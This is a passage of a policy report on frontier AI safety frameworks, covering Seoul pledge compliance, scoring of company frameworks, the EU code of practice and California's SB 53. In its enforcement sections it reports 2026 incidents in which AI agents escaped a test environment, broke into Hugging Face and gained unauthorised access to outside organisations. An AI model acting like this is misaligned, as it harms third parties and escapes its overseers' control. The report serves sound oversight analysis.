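Four more companies signed after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

| When | Companies that published a framework |
|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
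| About 3–10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| By late March 2025, probably after the deadline | xAI, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by March 2026 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Some of these dates rest on indirect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) dates Naver's framework to 2024. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, appears to list them in order of publication. Magic comes just before Naver. G42, Cohere and Microsoft come after Meta, which published on 3 February, and before Amazon, whose file name ends in "2-9". The file name of xAI's draft gives 20 February, though an earlier copy may have existed. All twelve frameworks appear in the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

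Counts of the companies that broke the promise differ depending on whether they include IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists the two separately from the six signatories that published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the 20 signatories failed to honour the commitment, presumably including IBM and Samsung. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

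The Midas Project, an American watchdog, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fulfilled every part of the pledge (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025, a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy). Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta, which had published on time, so Midas was evidently grading the frameworks' contents as well as whether they had been published.

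The number of companies with a framework then stopped growing. When Stelling and colleagues revised their study in March 2026, they still listed the same twelve frameworks and the same six companies with nothing. No later count of all 20 signatories seems to have appeared by early December. Every company that published therefore did so before the deadline or within about six weeks of it. The others had already missed the date without penalty, so they had little reason to hurry.

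Most of the published frameworks also remained unchanged. At the end of 2025, METR's index showed updates only for xAI and the three companies that already had frameworks before Seoul. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy.

### Whether the pledge caused the frameworks

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft provide the best evidence that the pledge had an effect. The British government had asked all three about capability scaling in 2023, and for 15 months none of them published a policy. Then, with a deadline approaching, all three published within about a week of each other. Their models and everyone's understanding of the risks had also improved, but those changes don't explain the timing.

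Expected regulation is a more serious alternative explanation for why companies published frameworks. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* that under the second draft of the EU code of practice, out by January 2025, signatories would already have been expected to adopt a framework and make it available to the EU's AI Office. A company that expected to sign the code might have written a framework even without the summit pledge. But the Paris deadline probably led companies to publish sooner, and a framework written for regulators would not have had to be public.

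Comparing signatories with companies that stayed out is less informative. Stelling and colleagues point out that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework, whereas 12 of the 20 signatories published one. But the companies most willing to write a framework were probably also the most willing to sign. Some companies outside the pledge also made similar promises. Pistillo reports that 17 Chinese developers made a separate set of safety commitments in 2024.

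Signing the pledge without publishing a framework seems to have made little difference. The signatories Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did no better in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed. Those grades cover much more than frameworks.

The pledge was probably the main reason the February 2025 frameworks came out when they did, and part of the reason they exist. It cannot have caused the first three frameworks. Its effect on Magic's and Naver's is harder to judge because they came out well before the deadline.

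### How much of the promise they kept

A company could publish a framework but leave out elements it had promised to include. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements. Three are central to the Seoul text: capability thresholds, which METR found in nine frameworks; conditions for halting deployment, also found in nine; and conditions for halting development, found in eight.

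Only six companies had frameworks with all three central elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR's March edition classified several frameworks differently but identified the same six. Three of the six had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge can have added at most three such frameworks. Cohere's framework had none of the three elements. It focuses on risks to business customers, such as insecure code. Cohere argued that research on self-replicating AI was too immature to justify including that risk.

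METR's count is also lenient, because a framework can be counted as containing an element even if it heavily qualifies it. In February 2025 Meta promised its strictest security measures only as far as they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text makes no exception for cost or what competitors do.

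### Scoring the frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the French nonprofit SaferAI, examined the frameworks' wording more closely. They turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider".

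| First published | Overall scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| After Seoul | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, Nvidia 16%, xAI 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 16% |

The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any framework for each criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying from one another. Low scores are unsurprising for a young industry measured against much older ones, and Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational.

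Frameworks that companies wrote after the pledge scored about half as high, on average, as those written before it. The deadline may have led reluctant companies to write thin frameworks, but several of the later companies make less capable models and may have had less to plan for, and the earlier companies had already revised their documents. G42's third place also warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

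One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. This criterion nearly matches the Seoul promise to define intolerable risk.

| Company | What the framework gives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outcomes to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | 75% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but no limit for loss of control | 50% |
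| Google DeepMind | "heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined | 10% |

The scale has fixed steps of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 10% for barely acknowledging the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. xAI's figures are more exact than Meta's descriptions, but xAI lost marks for leaving out a category of risk.

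A second criterion is whether companies state the probability as well as the severity of harm they would accept, for example less than a 1% chance a year of damage above $500 million. No company scored more than 10%. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no probability it would accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 1% chance of such harm would be too high.

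Companies did a little better on the promise to stop, and four reached 50%. OpenAI would halt development at its highest capability level. Meta would also stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the rule might not apply if a rival's model could do the same. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

This kind of scoring involves judgement. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed the results for consistency. This is a weaker check than having two people score everything separately, though Stelling and colleagues published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

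The study also scores the text of the frameworks rather than the companies' conduct. It doesn't count model cards or research papers, so Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. On 24 of the study's 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Stelling and colleagues suggest that smaller developers may have useful practices that the leading companies could adopt, or may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

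### Revisions without reasons

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in 2025, while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. In several places the new wording was weaker.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | No commitment |
| xAI, contacting law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
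| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Acceleration of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, revising its safety arguments | Will revise them | May do so "if deemed necessary" |

Google DeepMind also began letting staff justify a release by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models. But the same revision also added harmful manipulation to the risks covered, and the company announced the changes under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework".

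xAI's changes are more worrying because of what happened between the two versions. Its February draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The draft did not bind xAI, and the company may have had a good reason for the change. But thresholds are supposed to make a company act when a model crosses them, and here the company removed them instead.

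At Seoul both companies had promised to publicly explain any changes to their approach. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording, though they accept that the companies may have learned something or kept stricter rules internally. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its general promise to pause. That kept its Seoul promise to explain changes, but it gave up much of the more important Seoul promise to stop.

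### What legislators could take from them

On a more favourable view, the pledge turned a practice of three companies into an industry norm that lawmakers could then require. The order of events only partly supports this. The EU's drafters had put a framework into their code by January 2025, when only five companies had published one, so they cannot have taken the idea from the February batch. They may have taken it from the pledge itself or from the earliest frameworks. California's SB 53 became law after all twelve frameworks had appeared, and by then legislators could point to companies already doing some of what the law would require.

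A less favourable view is that companies met the deadline with documents too vague to bind them. Stelling and colleagues lean towards this view, concluding that the frameworks are currently more useful for a company's own learning than as promises outsiders can enforce. Some vagueness is reasonable when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it is harder to justify when a revision replaces a number with "historical rates".

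Both views are partly right, and how much vague wording matters depends on how a law uses the frameworks. The EU code requires measurable risk tiers, so a company can't satisfy it just by submitting the framework it wrote for Seoul. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe their approach to thresholds and then comply with their own framework. Under that kind of rule, a company commits to very little by writing "may" but risks a fine by writing "will".

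## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission's AI Office published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, as it was for the summit pledges, but the code explains how to comply with the EU AI Act, a law that applies to companies whether or not they sign.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" of large-scale harm, must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training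 it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

A duty to assess and reduce risks is almost as vague as an ethics principle, so independent experts wrote the code to supply the detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the code gained official standing on 1 August 2025, when the Commission and a board of member states endorsed it as adequate.

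When checking signatories, the Commission will concentrate on whether they follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must show by some other means that it complies with the Act, and explain those means to the AI Office. Latham & Watkins suggest that the office may still expect something comparable to the code, although insisting on the code's exact terms would in effect make it mandatory. Signatories can still be fined, but the office will take their commitments into account when it sets the amount.

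The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, and one with €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The AI Office can also demand information, test models, order changes, and restrict or recall a model.

Models released since 2 August 2025 have had to comply with the rules from the start, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. The office also promised to assume good faith if signatories didn't implement the whole code immediately. Anything companies did in the first year therefore anticipated enforcement rather than responding to it.

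### Three measures as instructions

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through the code measure by measure. Three of them produce the main documents.

| | Model documentation form | Safety and security framework | Model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Licence, version, design, intended uses, training method, data sources, energy and computing power | When to test, measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, who is responsible | The model's design and behaviour, risk assessments, safeguards, outside evaluators' reports |
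| Deadline | Before release in the EU | Within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release | Before release |
| Who is responsible | The company, which must publish a contact point | People the company appoints to oversee, own, monitor and check risk management | The same people |
| Who sees it | The AI Office on request; businesses building on the model, for the parts they need | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days | The AI Office |

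The documentation form resembles a model card but carries a legal duty. A business that builds on a model can request the information it needs and should normally get it within 14 days. This right is useful because customers can't force a developer to fill in an empty model card. Developers must keep the form up to date and store it for ten years, but the code only encourages them to publish it.

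The framework must contain measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of the company's models has reached. The company must describe its safeguards for each tier, and it must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. It has to leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what a model can do or someone gets around a safeguard. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must not proceed. A company could still choose lenient criteria, as it could after the Seoul summit, but it now has to justify them to a regulator.

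The code gives developers little time to finish their frameworks. A developer must finish within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model it is training has met the threshold, and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies the Commission on 1 July and plans to release the model on 1 October, the four-week rule sets the deadline at 29 July, well before the 17 September deadline under the two-week rule. The developer must then send the AI Office the full text within five business days. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year and record a reason for each change. Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their public frameworks in 2025 without clear reasons, which this rule would not allow.

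The timing rules for the model report are looser. A developer must send the report to the AI Office before releasing the model but does not need the office's approval, so it could apparently submit the report the evening before a launch. The developer must update the report if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a new use for the model.

The code sets out responsibility more clearly than most voluntary commitments do. Latham & Watkins note that it gives specific guidance on dividing up the work, including supervision by the management board. The company decides who fills the roles. The documentation form does not divide up responsibility in this way.

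### Who signed, and who refused

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the code, and OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). By 1 August, 26 companies had signed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among them. Anthropic also signed.

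Google signed the code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the company remained concerned that the AI Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. He also warned against requirements that would expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta was still bound by the Act and had to work out its own way to prove compliance.

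xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. xAI's choice is a little surprising, because the safety chapter demands by far the most work.

### What they did afterwards

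The code's clearest effects are small and administrative. OpenAI now has a form that European customers can use to request documentation for its models, and that anyone can use to complain about its compliance with "the Copyright Chapter of the Code of Practice". The transparency chapter requires a contact point for documentation requests, and the copyright chapter requires one for complaints. OpenAI very likely created the complaints channel because of the code, since the form refers to the copyright chapter by name.

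OpenAI also claims larger effects. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, the company wrote that it had strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency in line with the EU framework. It had a strong incentive to write this because it was about to face a new regulator. OpenAI had also taken part in drafting the code, as it mentions in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), so some of the practices that match the text may already have been its own.

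Signing the code did not go with greater public transparency. Meta, which refused to sign, scored lower in the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 than in 2024, but so did five signatories, including Mistral, which finished below Meta. Mistral and xAI also received worse safety grades than Meta from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. These comparisons include only one large company that refused to sign. Meta also had the same legal duties as the signatories, so even a real effect of the Act might not show up as a difference between them.

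The comparison over time is more promising. Before the code took effect, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily. That provides a baseline, but nobody seems to have repeated the exercise since.

### Tracing the list of risks

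The code names four systemic risks that signatories must always examine. If a company added one of these risks to its framework after July 2025 and used the code's name for it, the code is a likely source.

| Risk in the code | In company frameworks before July 2025 | Added or extended afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Already common, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Nothing that points to the code |
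| Cyber offence | Already in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's | Nothing that points to the code |
| Loss of control | Named in xAI's draft; Google DeepMind's covered models that deceive their overseers | Google DeepMind, September 2025: models that resist being directed or shut down |
| Harmful manipulation | Not in Google DeepMind's; OpenAI had tracked persuasion but dropped it in April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |

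Testing for weapons and hacking risks can't show whether the code changed what developers did, because companies were testing for both long before the experts started drafting it. The code probably took these two risks from the companies' frameworks.

Harmful manipulation is the best match between the code and a developer's framework. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had no such category. The company added one under the same name in September 2025, less than two months after Google signed the code. Google DeepMind presented the addition as a product of its own research on how AI manipulates people. That research did exist, and it explains why the company was able to write a threshold for manipulation, but it explains the timing and the name less well. The code probably influenced at least those two things, although Google's lawyers could have prompted the same change because they expected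 the Act to be enforced, even if nobody at Google DeepMind cared about the code.

The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Google DeepMind had already written about deceptive models in February 2025, and the September text extended that work. Several incidents and a lot of research during the year gave the company other reasons to extend it.

OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks in its first framework, in December 2023, well before the code existed. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies, such as its rules against political campaigning. Three months later it agreed to sign the code, under which it must give the AI Office an analysis of manipulation for each model with systemic risk, whatever its public framework covers.

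Anthropic also signed the code, but the main thresholds in its July 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy still concern weapons and AI research, not manipulation. The code allows this because a company can give the AI Office a fuller framework than the one on its website.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The office began enforcement with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

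It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the EU's copyright rules, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none at all, which suggests that a year of legal duty without enforcement had achieved rather little on this point. Virkkunen would not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about three other subjects:

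- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the advice
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

These questions closely follow the code's safety chapter. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative before these requests, and that the office now expects companies to have used the time to prepare. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine it for not replying.

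The office soon had more to ask about. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

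By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It asked because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient in its view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which describes a Euronews report. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). No fine, restriction or recall seems to have followed by early December.

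It is unclear whether the office could impose one in these cases. The Commission maintains that the duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But the Act, like a product safety law, is built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and some of the models that escaped were still in testing. Soares (2026) interviewed several experts about this for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, said there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a company could respond to a threatened restriction by saying it had switched to a different model, and suggested holding signatories to what they had promised in the code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. That may be more practical, since the code's safety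 chapter covers development as well as release.

### An incident OpenAI did not report

The rule on serious incidents sets a firm deadline, but the deadline can fail because nobody has defined what triggers it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents interacted with RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers disclosed the May incident in September and claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

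A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also hadn't reported its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board. The company said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting flaws. Soares says the Act required the missing report. Euractiv is more cautious because the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The article suggests that OpenAI may simply be reading the duty narrowly.

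In September 2025, Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code left unanswered. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future cases may not be. So OpenAI could meet every deadline in the code without telling the AI Office about an incident it judged to be minor.

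Pressure from the Commission and the press may have had some effect. Early in September the Commission warned developers to take incident reports seriously. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misbehaving models and announced an internal procedure for reporting them faster. However, the RubyGems story had broken a few days earlier, and that embarrassment alone could have prompted OpenAI to act. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

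### Reports that outsiders cannot read

Under the code, a company sends its full framework and model reports to the AI Office and publishes summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It does not have to publish summaries for a model that qualifies as no more dangerous than one already assessed. The code's largest effects may therefore be in documents that only the company and the regulator will see.

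Mistral's case shows how little can be learned from the public record. The company signed the entire code in 2025, but by March 2026 it had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. Outsiders can't tell whether it sent a framework to the AI Office, had no new model that required one, or ignored the code.

Even the dates of incident reports are hard to establish. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Both can be true if the notice came after the post, or if the office didn't tell Parliament. The date on OpenAI's report would settle this, but the report is confidential.

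Companies have a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. A model report may reveal a developer's training methods to competitors, so Google's worry about trade secrets is fair. Details of a company's defences would help anyone trying to steal a model, and a full description of a successful jailbreak could serve as instructions. Staff may also admit more to a regulator than in a document that journalists and rivals will read. The thin public frameworks that companies wrote for Seoul are some evidence of this.

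These reasons justify hiding particular passages, but not the existence of a report or the date it arrived. The Commission revealed no trade secret, for example, when it confirmed that OpenAI had filed nothing on RubyGems. A company could also disclose which risk tier a model has reached without helping a thief.

The public could still learn how a model behaves without seeing the developer's report on it, if independent evaluators use the access the code gives them. Signatories must give enough of these evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But access comes only after release, and not all the models that broke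 out of their tests in 2026 would have qualified.

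## California's frontier AI law

California requires developers to publish much of what the EU lets them send privately to a regulator. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state doesn't approve the framework or set a minimum level of safety, but it can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework.

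### What a developer has to do

The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two classes of company. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

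| Duty | Who | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and security | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Intended uses, restrictions, languages and similar facts; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
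| Report on internal use | Large developers | A confidential summary of catastrophic risks from models the company uses itself | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | What happened and why it qualifies | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | No retaliation against risk staff; large developers also need an anonymous internal channel | Monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel |

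The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Developers can put the contents of a transparency report in a system card, so those that already published system cards needed no new kind of document. They don't have to disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, which can leave outsiders unsure whether the law covers it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the law's computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for future legislation.

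SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. But an older California law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53, as Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff.

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish a required document, mislead the public about their compliance, fail to report an incident or don't follow their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers. Even the maximum is tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, a rate of $1 million about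 every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company with that revenue would be about $600 million.

### What developers published

All five developers in the table below had a public safety policy before SB 53 took effect, according to METR's list of such documents. The law therefore can't be why the companies first published those policies, though it may be why they later added to them.

| Developer | Policy before the law | Later publication | What was new |
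|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | A separate legal document, with tiers for cyber offence |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tiers for loss of control, and a section on harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | New or updated framework by July 2026 | Fuller text |
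| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | New or updated framework by July 2026 | Fuller text |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | New or updated framework by July 2026 | Fuller text |

The last three rows rely on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which links the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. California's deadline had passed six months earlier, so EU enforcement in August may have mattered more. The institute also found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

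Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its compliance framework covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The scaling policy was therefore not Anthropic's official framework under the law when the company dropped its general promise to pause two months later. Even if it had been, Anthropic could have made the change by publishing a justification within 30 days.

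OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly which document served as its SB 53 framework from January to May, but it was almost certainly the Preparedness Framework. In February, critics accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, and therefore the law. OpenAI disputed their reading of the text and said it was complying with SB 53.

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its official framework under the California law and the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI also wrote that it had designed the document to meet legal requirements. Companies rarely state so plainly why they wrote a policy, and this is strong evidence that regulation caused the document. But it is hard to tell how much was due to California and how much to the EU. OpenAI published the framework five months after SB 53 took effect and about two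 months before EU enforcement began, and harmful manipulation is one of the EU code's named risks but not one of California's.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, thought this rating should have triggered special safeguards. The safeguards were meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

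OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, it wrote that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies, which its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed.

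Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode replied that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That last objection is persuasive even if OpenAI's reading was honest, because a rule does little to constrain a company that can decide what it means in the same report that announces the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

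### The missing risk tiers

A second dispute, over the May framework, began in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned a risk tier from the May framework. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework.

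| Risk | What OpenAI's May framework provides | What the system cards gave, according to Forlini |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers; an estimate of how severe and likely harm is | No tier, but a rating under the older framework ("critical" for Astra) |
| Weapons | Three tiers; the same kind of estimate | No tier |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers; an approach that "remains exploratory" | No tier and no matching section |
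| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory; the same kind of estimate | No tier and no matching section |

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because OpenAI named the newer document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the law.

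However, OpenAI promised less than the news report suggests. Forlini says the framework commits OpenAI to assigning every new model a tier in all four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. But OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and its section on safeguards doesn't match particular measures to particular tiers. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but didn't specifically promise to publish the tiers.

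The complaint is therefore weak on harmful manipulation, for which no tiers exist. OpenAI published a rating for cyber offence, and a prosecutor would have to show that using the older scale mattered. Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. The company wrote in May that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control that could fill the gap.

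If OpenAI made no such assessment, it probably broke its framework. If it made one but published no summary, it probably broke the transparency rule. Both conclusions assume that the models exceeded California's computing threshold. OpenAI could also argue that test results under other headings were enough. For example, its framework treats deception and self-improvement as possible causes of loss of control. A court may have to decide how closely a published summary must follow the framework's categories. Neither complaint seems to have led to a penalty under SB 53 by early December.

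### Why the July break-in didn't count

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the June and September releases. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July and called it a potential "warning shot" about loss of control, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But the state said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, Pho (2026) found in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

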